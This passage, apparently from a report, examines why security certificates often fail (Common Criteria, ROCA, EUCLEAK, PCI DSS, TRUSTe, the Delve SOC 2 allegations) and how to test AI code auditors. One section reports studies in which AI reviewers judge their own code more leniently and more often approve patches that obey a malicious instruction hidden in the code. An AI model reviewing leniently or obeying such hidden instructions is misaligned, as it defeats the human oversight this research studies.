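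The security target also names an evaluation assurance level (EAL):

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

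The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory checks the vendor's claims. At EAL1 it mostly checks that the product works as its documents describe, at EAL4 it also studies the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 it requires mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level does not mean the vendor has claimed more. If the electricity company wrote a security target that covered its login page but left out the bills, a laboratory could confirm every claim at a high level and Anna could still read a stranger's bill.

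Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Its security target followed a protection profile for well-managed organisations with non-hostile users, where the only threats are careless or casual attempts to breach security. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explained that this offered little assurance to anyone connected to the internet. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was still true, because Microsoft had never claimed that the product would resist determined outsiders. But few buyers read security targets, and "EAL4" alone is easily mistaken for a security rating.

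### Certified chips with weak keys

ROCA was a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon, and a narrow certification scope does not explain it. Many of these chips had certificates at EAL5 or above. Governments put the chips in identity cards, and manufacturers put them in laptops and in security keys, the small devices people plug in to log in.

The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA private key is based on two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Anyone who can work out the primes from the product can impersonate the owner. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software saved time by considering only numbers of the form

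*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

where *k* and *a* are random, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and *M* is the product of many small primes. In a common size of key, each secret prime has 1,024 bits and *M* has 971. That leaves about 53 bits for *k*. An attacker who guesses *a* therefore knows most of what there is to know about the prime, and a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith supplies the rest. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed how to reduce the number of guesses by replacing *M* with one of its divisors. They estimated that breaking a key of this size would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and a key of half the length $40 to $80.

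The flaw is easy to detect in a public key. Dividing 65,537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing any power of it by 11 leaves either 1 or 10. Since *M* is a multiple of 11, both secret primes also leave 1 or 10, and so does their product. With 37 in place of 11, the only possible remainders are 1, 10 and 26. About one ordinary key in 60 would pass both tests by chance (2/10 × 3/36), and adding more small primes makes such a false match practically impossible.

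Infineon's security targets listed RSA key generation among the chips' functions, so the laboratories had not been told to ignore it. But BSI's certification reports carry a standard notice that the procedure did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The keys also passed any ordinary test, because they had the right length, were made from real primes, and encrypted and signed correctly. Laboratories that evaluate such chips put much of their effort into physical attacks, and they most likely missed the flaw because nobody examined a large number of keys for patterns. Infineon kept the method secret, so outsiders could not review it. The researchers worked it out by studying the keys. In November 2017 Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

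In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab published another flaw in Infineon's software, EUCLEAK, which was clearly the kind of flaw the laboratories test for. To make a signature by a method called ECDSA, a chip does a calculation on a fresh secret number, and on Infineon's chips the time this took depended on the number. Roche opened a YubiKey 5, a popular security key, held a probe near the chip for a few minutes, and calculated the private key from the radio emissions he recorded. His equipment cost about $11,000. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria.

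If each of those 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2%. But they were almost certainly not independent, because evaluators of a finished card or passport can rely on the chip's existing certificate, and laboratories share ideas about which attacks to try. Eighty clean reports on the same software may therefore have provided little more assurance than a few would have.

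Infineon had written a fix by the time Roche published, but to his knowledge it had not yet passed an evaluation. When a certificate applies to only one exact version, customers may for a while have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

### Compliant until the breach

Companies that handle payment cards have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies introduced in 2004. Large companies hire an approved assessor each year. The assessor examines the company's software and its practices, such as who has passwords and how quickly staff install updates.

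An assessor found Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, compliant in April 2008. Intruders had entered its corporate network by SQL injection in late 2007, and they later captured the details of about 130 million cards. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies in March. Ellen Richey, then Visa's head of risk, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors' audits had been "of no value whatsoever". The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and thieves began to steal the details of 40 million cards that November. Banks sued the assessors in a few such cases.

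Richey may have been right, but her remark is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Even if compliance gave no protection, investigators would therefore find that about 70% of breached companies had lapsed. They would probably find more, because they search harder than an annual assessor and know that something went wrong. The standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, so they can nearly always find one the company failed to meet.

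The card companies can protect the standard's reputation by deciding after a breach that the breached company was not compliant. But a customer deciding beforehand whether to trust a processor has only the assessor's verdict, which may no longer be true a week later.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that checked their privacy policies for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested what the seal meant by comparing TRUSTe's list of members with ratings of about half a million popular websites by a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated tests downloaded programs from websites and gave them email addresses to see what mail arrived.

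| | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|
| Websites with the TRUSTe seal | 5.4% |
| Websites without it | 2.5% |

A visitor who used Bayes' rule correctly would have more than doubled the odds that a website was untrustworthy on seeing its seal.

Economists call the mechanism adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a website whose owner plans to send spam gains a lot. If the certifier's requirements are easy, both can meet them with about the same effort, so the spammer is more likely to apply. TRUSTe mainly asked websites to follow their own privacy policies, and its certified members included distributors of unwanted advertising software. In a settlement announced in 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 over the US Federal Trade Commission's charge that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised.

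Edelman also studied a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, which reviewed each company's history and the complaints against it. Websites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. Strict requirements can prevent adverse selection, but they also limit how many customers a certifier can sign up.

### Who chooses the certifier

*Certification and Evaluation* (Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, 2009) concentrates on who issues certificates, whereas adverse selection concerns who applies for them. A vendor seeking a Common Criteria certificate chooses and pays the laboratory, and the buyers who will rely on the certificate have no part in the contract. If one laboratory asks hard questions and another finishes sooner, the vendor has good reason to choose the second, and the first must relax its standards or lose business. Laboratories therefore compete on price and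 ease, and the vendors who hire a laboratory may mind less than one would hope if it misses a flaw.

Government oversight limits this competition, because the body that issues certificates can reject poor work. But vendors sometimes advertise products as evaluated when that body has not certified them. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), for example, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two widely used terminals into which British shoppers typed their PINs, and found that a thief could tap the card data with a needle or a bent paper clip. The banks' trade association had described such terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, but the British certification authority had not certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret.

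The Orange Book's evaluators had no such incentive, but their work was slow and expensive for taxpayers. Who pays the certifier has therefore mattered a great deal, and several reforms try to stop the certifier's income from depending on its verdict.

### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

The most recent dispute over the payment of certifiers concerns SOC 2, a type of report on how a company protects the data it holds for others. Corporate customers often demand one before they sign a contract. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and state law requires a licensed accountant to do the work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The accountant examines the company's controls, such as background checks on staff or the removal of old accounts, and gives an opinion on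 whether they are suitable and whether they work.

Dozens of technology companies now sell tools that gather the evidence for this examination. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that some promised results in weeks or even hours and passed clients to accounting firms in their own networks. Accountants at other firms said they faced intense pressure on fees. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained of reports that were identical except for the client's logo. The accountants quoted compete with these networks, so they had an interest in criticising them. Still, the arrangement strengthens the incentive that Anderson and Fuloria described, because a tool company that sends an accounting firm hundreds of clients can take all of them elsewhere if the firm is too strict.

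A month later, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver made much more serious accusations against one tool company, Delve. Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million. It advertised AI that could prepare a company for such reports in days. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company had produced false evidence and written the auditors' conclusions for them. The writer was a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. None of the allegations in the table is an established fact.

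| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Delve generated practically identical reports for all its clients | Standard controls and auditors' templates make similar reports normal |
| Delve wrote the test procedures and the auditor's conclusions before any independent review | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports |
| Clients could accept invented board minutes, risk assessments and security exercises with a click | These are templates, and customers must revise and complete them |
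| More than 99% of recent clients used one of two audit firms, which signed without real checks | Customers can bring their own auditor or choose an accredited firm from Delve's network |

The evidence for the first allegation was a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly shared the same standard text, including its grammatical errors. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* reports that DeepDelver also claimed to have found identical lists of controls on 321 of 322 public web pages where Delve's clients described their security.

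Shared wording by itself is weak evidence of fraud, because hundreds of young software companies that rent the same cloud servers may well need the same controls. Identical test results would be stronger evidence, and conclusions written before the tests would be stronger still. Delve says that clients receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, so the dispute is largely about what those drafts contained and whether anyone did the testing afterwards.

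DeepDelver's account also shows what attracted clients. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. The client's public security page listed measures such as data-recovery exercises before the client had done any work. DeepDelver admits that the client adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. If this is true, the client got what it wanted at the time, and the people misled were its own customers. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that at least one listed company's filings to the US financial regulator mentioned a SOC 2 audit based on Delve's work.

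On 3 April 2026 Delve's founders described the posts as a smear campaign based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*, a summary of a later company statement, reports that Delve offered its active customers free new audits and stopped all automation that affected audit work. None of these steps is an admission or a finding of wrongdoing. A class action in Texas over a data breach names Delve among the defendants, but its claims were unproven when ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) described it in April.

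The accounting profession has responded to the problem of identical security reports but has not ruled on Delve. US accounting firms must let other accountants inspect samples of their work, a system called peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that SOC 2 examinations do not meet professional standards if a firm does not adapt them to each client and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. In May the AICPA warned reviewers that they often cannot detect this from a single file. When they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short schedule, they may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them. If the allegations about Delve's reports are true, the firms that signed them would probably fail such a comparison.

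Peer review can also come late. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signs reports within days could issue many in that time.

DeepDelver also claims that Delve's product contained practically no AI, while Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often AI auditors make mistakes, though it is better evidence that buyers will accept "AI" as the reason an audit has become so fast and cheap.

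### What certificates achieved

Certificates still had some value. The Common Criteria gave buyers and vendors in many countries shared terms for describing what a product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. A buyer who read the security target for Windows 2000 could learn that the system was unsuitable for a hostile network. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American part of the scheme and reported that evaluations had uncovered flaws, which vendors could then fix, and had improved how vendors developed software. It also found that the scheme had no measures of its effectiveness, so nobody could tell how large these benefits were.

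Certificates also enforce some minimum practices. The payment-card standard forbids merchants to keep a card's printed security code after a payment has gone through, so a thief who copies a compliant merchant's database doesn't get the codes. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, requires five basic measures, including firewalls and prompt security updates. According to the British government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference must come from the kind of organisation that applies, but even a much smaller effect would be valuable.

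Certification makes the worst products harder to sell. A vendor with no design documents and no record of testing will struggle to obtain an EAL4 certificate. Certified chips have also become harder to attack. The EUCLEAK attack required possession of the device, special equipment and considerable skill, and Roche still recommended that people use an affected security key rather than no key.

### Which faults carry over to AI auditors

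An AI auditor's client can choose a narrow scope just as easily as a vendor writing a security target. The electricity company could leave the billing code out of the scan and truthfully advertise a clean report. Payment creates the same problem. Losing a client matters to the company that sells the language model, though not to the model itself, and that company decides how long the auditor searches and how certain it must be before it reports a flaw. Suppliers may make an auditor more lenient without intending to, by adopting whichever settings keep customers happiest.

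The lesson of EUCLEAK probably applies more strongly to AI audits. Different laboratories employ different people, even if they share methods, while thousands of companies may use the same model. If the model fails to recognise a type of flaw, that flaw could survive in all of their software, and the many clean reports would make the model look reliable.

Low-cost audits may weaken adverse selection. Both careful and careless companies will have them, so a clean report will no longer be a bad sign the way TRUSTe's seal was. But it will also be less useful for telling them apart. A buyer would learn more from an audit with a demanding scope, which a careless company would struggle to pass.

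AI audits need not be as slow as earlier schemes. The scans of Pillow described earlier cost about $161 each, and a company can scan every new version on the day it is ready. Customers would not have to use last year's software to get an audited version, as they did with Windows NT, or wait months for someone to evaluate a repair. A buyer with access to the source code can also pay for its own audit, which avoids the conflict that Anderson and Fuloria described. Most buyers of commercial software don't have that access, though a vendor could let an auditor of the buyer's choice examine the code without handing it over.

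Cheap audits could also settle some disputes of the kind that followed the Heartland breach. Nobody can check now what Heartland's staff were doing in April 2008, but a company can store the exact version of its code that an auditor examined. After a breach, an investigator could run the same model on that code again to find out whether the model usually misses the flaw. A newer model wouldn't be a fair test, since it may have been trained on reports of the breach.

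But cheap repetition gives sellers a new way to mislead. A vendor who disliked a laboratory's findings could try another, at great expense. A vendor who dislikes an AI auditor's findings can run it again in an hour. Suppose the electricity company's website has one serious flaw, and each scan has an independent 30% chance of missing it:

| Number of scans | Chance that at least one is clean | Chance that all are clean |
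|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Of ten scans, at least one would almost certainly find the flaw and at least one would almost certainly miss it, so a dishonest manager could show customers only a clean report. Real scans are less independent than this assumes, so both outcomes would be less likely. An honest manager who believes the first finding was a false alarm may also run the scan again, see no findings, and feel reassured. A customer who receives a single clean report should therefore ask how many scans the company ran and what the others found.

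## How to audit an AI auditor

The supplier of an AI auditor can measure how often it misses flaws but sells more if the miss rate looks low, so somebody independent should test the auditor. A tester is financially independent if its income does not depend on the result, and organisationally independent if it does not answer to the people who built, sell or chose the auditor. The electricity company's security team, for example, may earn fixed salaries but still report to the manager who wants to launch the website.

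Independence can also be technical, meaning that the checker tends not to make the same mistakes as what it checks. Two firms with separate owners and staff lack technical independence if both run the same language model.

### When a model reviews its own code

Suppose the electricity company has the same model write and review the bills page. If the model left out the ownership check because it didn't account for bills having owners, it may miss the gap in review too. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the type of vulnerability it tends to produce.

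Self-review still catches many errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and flagged 70 of them (79%). *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested whether models noticed when their own conversions of Python 2 programs to Python 3 had changed what the programs did. For instance, 7 divided by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. The models caught about 68% of these changes overall, but one model approved every error it had made, while the model with the most errors caught all of its own. Several models correctly explained the difference in division but still concluded that the program behaved as before.

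*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more lenient towards their own code than towards other people's, which the figures above do not show. Ten models rated the same work both in a fresh conversation and later in the conversation in which they had apparently produced it. In a coding test, the chance that a correct patch would get a better rating than an incorrect one fell from 99% in a fresh conversation to between 89% and 92% in the original one. In another test, models in the original conversation were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

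The bias came mainly from the code's position in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Starting a new session for the review is therefore an easy and useful precaution, although it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. The bias was also weak or absent when the models judged code from elsewhere, so a supplier that tests its auditor only on other people's code may overestimate how well the auditor reviews code it wrote itself.

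### How far different models share errors

Using a different model to check an AI audit should help, but how much is uncertain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

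Choosing the two best models may make their errors less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are accurate, come from the same developer or have the same basic design. Results on vulnerabilities are mixed. The older models in *QuiLL* (2025) largely detected the same CVEs, and none could correctly explain certain others. But in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), each of five models caught some flaws that the rest missed.

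Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what shared errors cost. Among ten language models that judged other systems' output, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

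With the same correlation *r*, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than five independent ones, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*.

Repeating an audit with the same model can add little. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had language models judge whether hardware designs met their specifications. Three of the models judged each design five times, and all five verdicts agreed in 93–94% of cases. Taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy.

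A tester can catch some errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes pairing each claim with its opposite, so that any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For example, an auditor might accept that every route to a bill checks that the user owns it and, when asked separately, accept that at least one route does not. But an auditor that is consistently wrong will pass this test, and so will two auditors that are wrong in the same way.

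### Planting flaws

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant flaws. The tester takes a program similar to the customer's, removes several ownership checks, confirms that each change creates a working vulnerability, and keeps a list of the flaws hidden from the auditor. The auditor then examines the program as it would any other, and the tester counts how many of the planted flaws the auditor reports.

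Suppose a supplier claims a recall of at least 95% for missing ownership checks, and the auditor finds every planted one. The tester wants enough flaws that an auditor with a recall of only 95% would have at most a 5% chance of such a perfect score. If it finds each flaw independently, its chance of finding all *n* is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

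The tester therefore needs 59 flaws. With 58, the chance of a perfect score would be 5.1%, just too high.

A test that allows no misses often fails good auditors too. The tester can allow some misses and keep the same standard of proof by planting more flaws:

| Misses allowed | Planted flaws needed | Chance that an auditor with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
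| 5 | 208 | 76% |

The tester must also count how many times a supplier attempts the test. An auditor with exactly 95% recall has a 4.8% chance of passing one 59-flaw test, but a supplier that quietly took 20 such tests would have a 63% chance of passing at least one.

An auditor can achieve high recall by flagging everything, so the tester should also include sound code. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. At that miss rate, it would have about a one in three chance of catching every flaw in a 59-flaw test. The tester should also read the explanations. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the faulty designs, but it identified the actual defect in only 41%.

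### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

An auditor that finds 95% of planted flaws may still miss many real ones if the planted flaws are easier to find. For the SATE VI exercise, Delaitre and colleagues added 26 bugs to the 49 already known in an old version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. Among static analysers that found any bugs, the average tool detected 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the existing ones.

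This gap between the detection rates for existing and planted bugs cannot serve as a standard correction, because it varied by type of bug. For errors in handling blocks of memory, the two rates were similar on average. For calculation errors, several tools found existing bugs but none found a planted one. Most existing bugs were of medium or high complexity, while ten of the planted ones were simple and another ten were almost impossible to detect. Many of the almost undetectable bugs came from adding a huge offset to a memory address, which a tool can hardly recognise as wrong without running the program.

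The repaired code can also reveal which version is flawed. In Sakai, a program for managing university courses, the researchers created SQL injection flaws by replacing a safe database method with an unsafe one. A tool could tell the two versions apart by the method's name, without understanding whether an attacker's input could reach the database. The researchers concluded that both versions should have used the unsafe method, with the repaired version filtering its input properly.

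Language models also catch planted bugs more easily than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds in the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The planted bugs typically changed a single symbol, while the real ones were mistakes AI systems had made in code they wrote to look right. Most were ordinary errors rather than vulnerabilities, but an auditor that reviews AI-written software faces the same problem.

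Some planted flaws are very hard to find. *The Truth About Bug Finders* (Noyes, 2016) reported that popular tools of the time found only about 2% of the flaws in researchers' test code. Copying real flaws is probably the best way to set the right level of difficulty. *GraftyVul* (2026) describes a system that takes vulnerabilities a security company found in its clients' software, recreates them in open-source projects, and supplies a working attack for each.

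The tester should also spread the flaws across several files. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that models tend to stop after reporting a few flaws. On C code, Qwen2.5-72B's recall was 91% with one flaw per file, 55% with three and 44% with five. Putting all 59 missing checks into one file would therefore make an auditor look much worse than it would be on an ordinary website.

### Testing on flaws found later

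Instead of using artificial flaws, a tester can collect real vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ends, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The tester then gives the auditor the older, vulnerable code and no internet access. But there may be few suitable flaws at first, and the tester needs a new collection for each new model.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for bugs in general. They took copies of 20 open-source projects as of 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best of ten models found 20.8% of them. Some fixes may have been in the models' training data, but the models were no better at finding bugs fixed early in the period than those fixed late, so memorization probably helped little.

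Most of the agents' other reports were correct too. A panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with a person who checked a sample, confirmed 84% of the reports that matched no fix. The agents had found different bugs from the ones the maintainers fixed. For bugs of the same type, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A tester who graded one AI against another's findings could therefore measure a much higher recall than if they graded it against the bugs people later discovered.

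### Blind second audits

A good test score does not prove that the auditor checked the electricity company's website as thoroughly, because a supplier could take the test at a more expensive reasoning setting than it uses for the scans it sells. Paina and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 5.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, which cost $8 for all 20 projects, to 17.3% at its highest, which cost $131.

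An outside body could check an AI auditor by repeating a random sample of its finished audits. The supplier must not know in advance which audits the outside body will choose. If 5 of 100 clean reports came from scans that had examined nothing, a random sample of 20 would have a 68% chance of including at least one of them.

The second auditor should not see the first report, because Liu and Gao found that models miss more vulnerabilities after reading false assurances. Once both auditors have finished, a person can investigate the differences between their reports.

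Running the same model again at the advertised setting is a good check for skipped work. To find the model's characteristic mistakes, the outside body needs a different model, a different method or a skilled person.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such checks can change auditors' behaviour comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain factories to hire private firms to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

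In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a new system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it for two years and left the rest in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
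| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones |

In the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. For particulate matter, where the deception had been among the worst, auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

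Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They think each depended on the others. Without repeated readings, for instance, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Other evidence from the study suggests that the second-year reward helped on its own. About 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year, but the share was similar in both systems, and the researchers tried several ways of adjusting for this. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

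### How far the result applies to software

Security auditing has much the same conflict of interest as factory auditing in Gujarat, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An industry body could collect a standard fee from software companies, assign auditors at random and repeat some of the audits. Repeating an audit with AI would cost far less than sending engineers to a factory.

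A second software audit may miss the same flaws as the first, whereas an engineer can measure a factory's emissions again with the same kind of instrument and get close to the true value. Paying AI auditors to agree with a second AI could make this worse, because a supplier would earn most by imitating that AI. It would be safer to base pay on how well the auditors find planted flaws.

Random assignment would also achieve less if most suppliers relied on the same few models. The industry body would then have to assign models as well as companies.

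The largest difference is that many of Gujarat's auditors could have reported the truth but chose not to. Better incentives can stop a supplier from cutting scans short or hiding findings, but they do not immediately enable a model to recognise a missing ownership check, though they may in time if suppliers earn more by improving recall. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity, while a software company with a bad audit may face no such penalty.

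### A public record of misses

The comparison of curl's later CVEs with the Mythos scan could become routine. Each clean report would go into a public record that lists the version examined, the files opened and the types of flaw covered. When a new CVE was published, the record's maintainers would look up every report on an affected version and mark whether the flaw was in scope. Buyers could then see which auditors had given the vulnerable code a clean report.

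The record would consist of naturally occurring flaws that neither the supplier nor the tester chose. It would also show mistakes that a list of opened files does not, provided the reports included the auditor's reasons, as the Mythos log did.

The record would fill slowly, however. Paina and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which maintainers fixed the 2,457 bugs, that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 bugs from that old code within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, the record would contain less than half of the five-year total after 18 months, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

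Raw counts of recorded misses would also be unfair. An auditor of curl would collect many because so many people search curl for flaws, while an equally poor auditor of an obscure program might have none. The fairest comparison is between auditors that examined the same version of a program for the same types of flaw. Private software like the electricity company's website would rarely appear in the counts, because flaws in a single company's website seldom get a CVE.

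### What suppliers should disclose

Buyers need better figures on how AI auditors perform. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had presented "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" when it announced its Mythos model. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not report how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance.

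Their complaint was mainly about false alarms, but someone who relies on a clean report also needs to know how often the auditor misses flaws. A single figure for recall, the share of flaws found, is not enough, because recall may differ between known and planted flaws. OpenAI reported that its auditor, then called Aardvark, found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in its test projects. If half of them had been planted and the auditor had found 99% of those, it would have found only 85% of the others. The size of the test also matters. Finding 23 of 25 flaws or 920 of 1,000 gives 92% recall, but the plausible range for the true recall is 74–99% in the first case and 90–94% in the second.

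A supplier could publish the following for each version of its auditor:

| Figure | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Flaws found and missed, by type | Whether the auditor can detect the flaws that matter to the buyer |
| False alarms on repaired code | Whether high recall comes from flagging nearly everything |
| Shares of test flaws that were planted, already public, or published after training | Whether easy flaws or memory inflated the score |
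| Model, settings and cost per scan in the test | Whether customers get the same auditor that took the test |
| All test runs, including failed ones | Whether the supplier chose its best result |
| Results on code by the same model | Whether the auditor is a useful check on its own work |
| Results by language and kind of software | Whether the test resembles the buyer's program |

The last row reflects another concern of Schneier and Lie, who expect models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They give no measurements, so suppliers have good reason to publish some.

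### Rules for assessors who use AI

The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the payment-card standard, has guidelines for assessors who use AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025). AI may review documents, source code and logs and draft parts of a report, but it may not decide whether a company meets a requirement or authorise a report's release. Assessors should tell clients how they will use AI and get consent before giving it client data.

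The guidelines also call for someone who did not develop the AI tool to check the accuracy of its output. They also bar the assessor from relying on the conclusions of any AI that the company under assessment uses to monitor its own compliance. The assessor must take separate samples and conduct interviews. So if the electricity company handled card payments, a clean report from its own AI auditor could not replace the assessor's work.

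People must review everything the AI produces, and the assessor remains responsible for errors. Human review is a sensible safeguard against false statements, which a reviewer can check against the evidence, but it is weaker against problems the AI missed, because a reviewer who reads only the AI's output has no statement to check. The council partly addresses this by asking assessor companies to compare AI results with manual assessments, test each tool on known benchmarks, and use it only for the kinds of evidence they have tested it on.

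Each company sets its own criteria for accuracy. One could require its tool to find 59 planted flaws without a miss, while another could require only five.

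## Who pays when a clean report is wrong

Suppose the electricity company bought its customer website from a software firm and paid for an AI audit before the launch. The auditor missed the flaw on the bills page and gave the website a clean report. An outside assessor read the report, did little else, and signed a certificate that the website met a security standard. A thief then worked through the bill numbers and copied 100,000 bills. The company spent €1.5 million on investigators, repairs and letters to customers. Fraudsters quoted customers' latest bills to trick them into paying €500,000, including €900 from Anna.

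Four parties besides the criminals, who seldom pay, might owe compensation: the software firm that made the website, the electricity company that ran it, the provider of the AI auditor, and the assessor who signed the certificate. How much each owes depends on what they promised, to whom, and what kind of loss followed.

### What the contracts leave to claim

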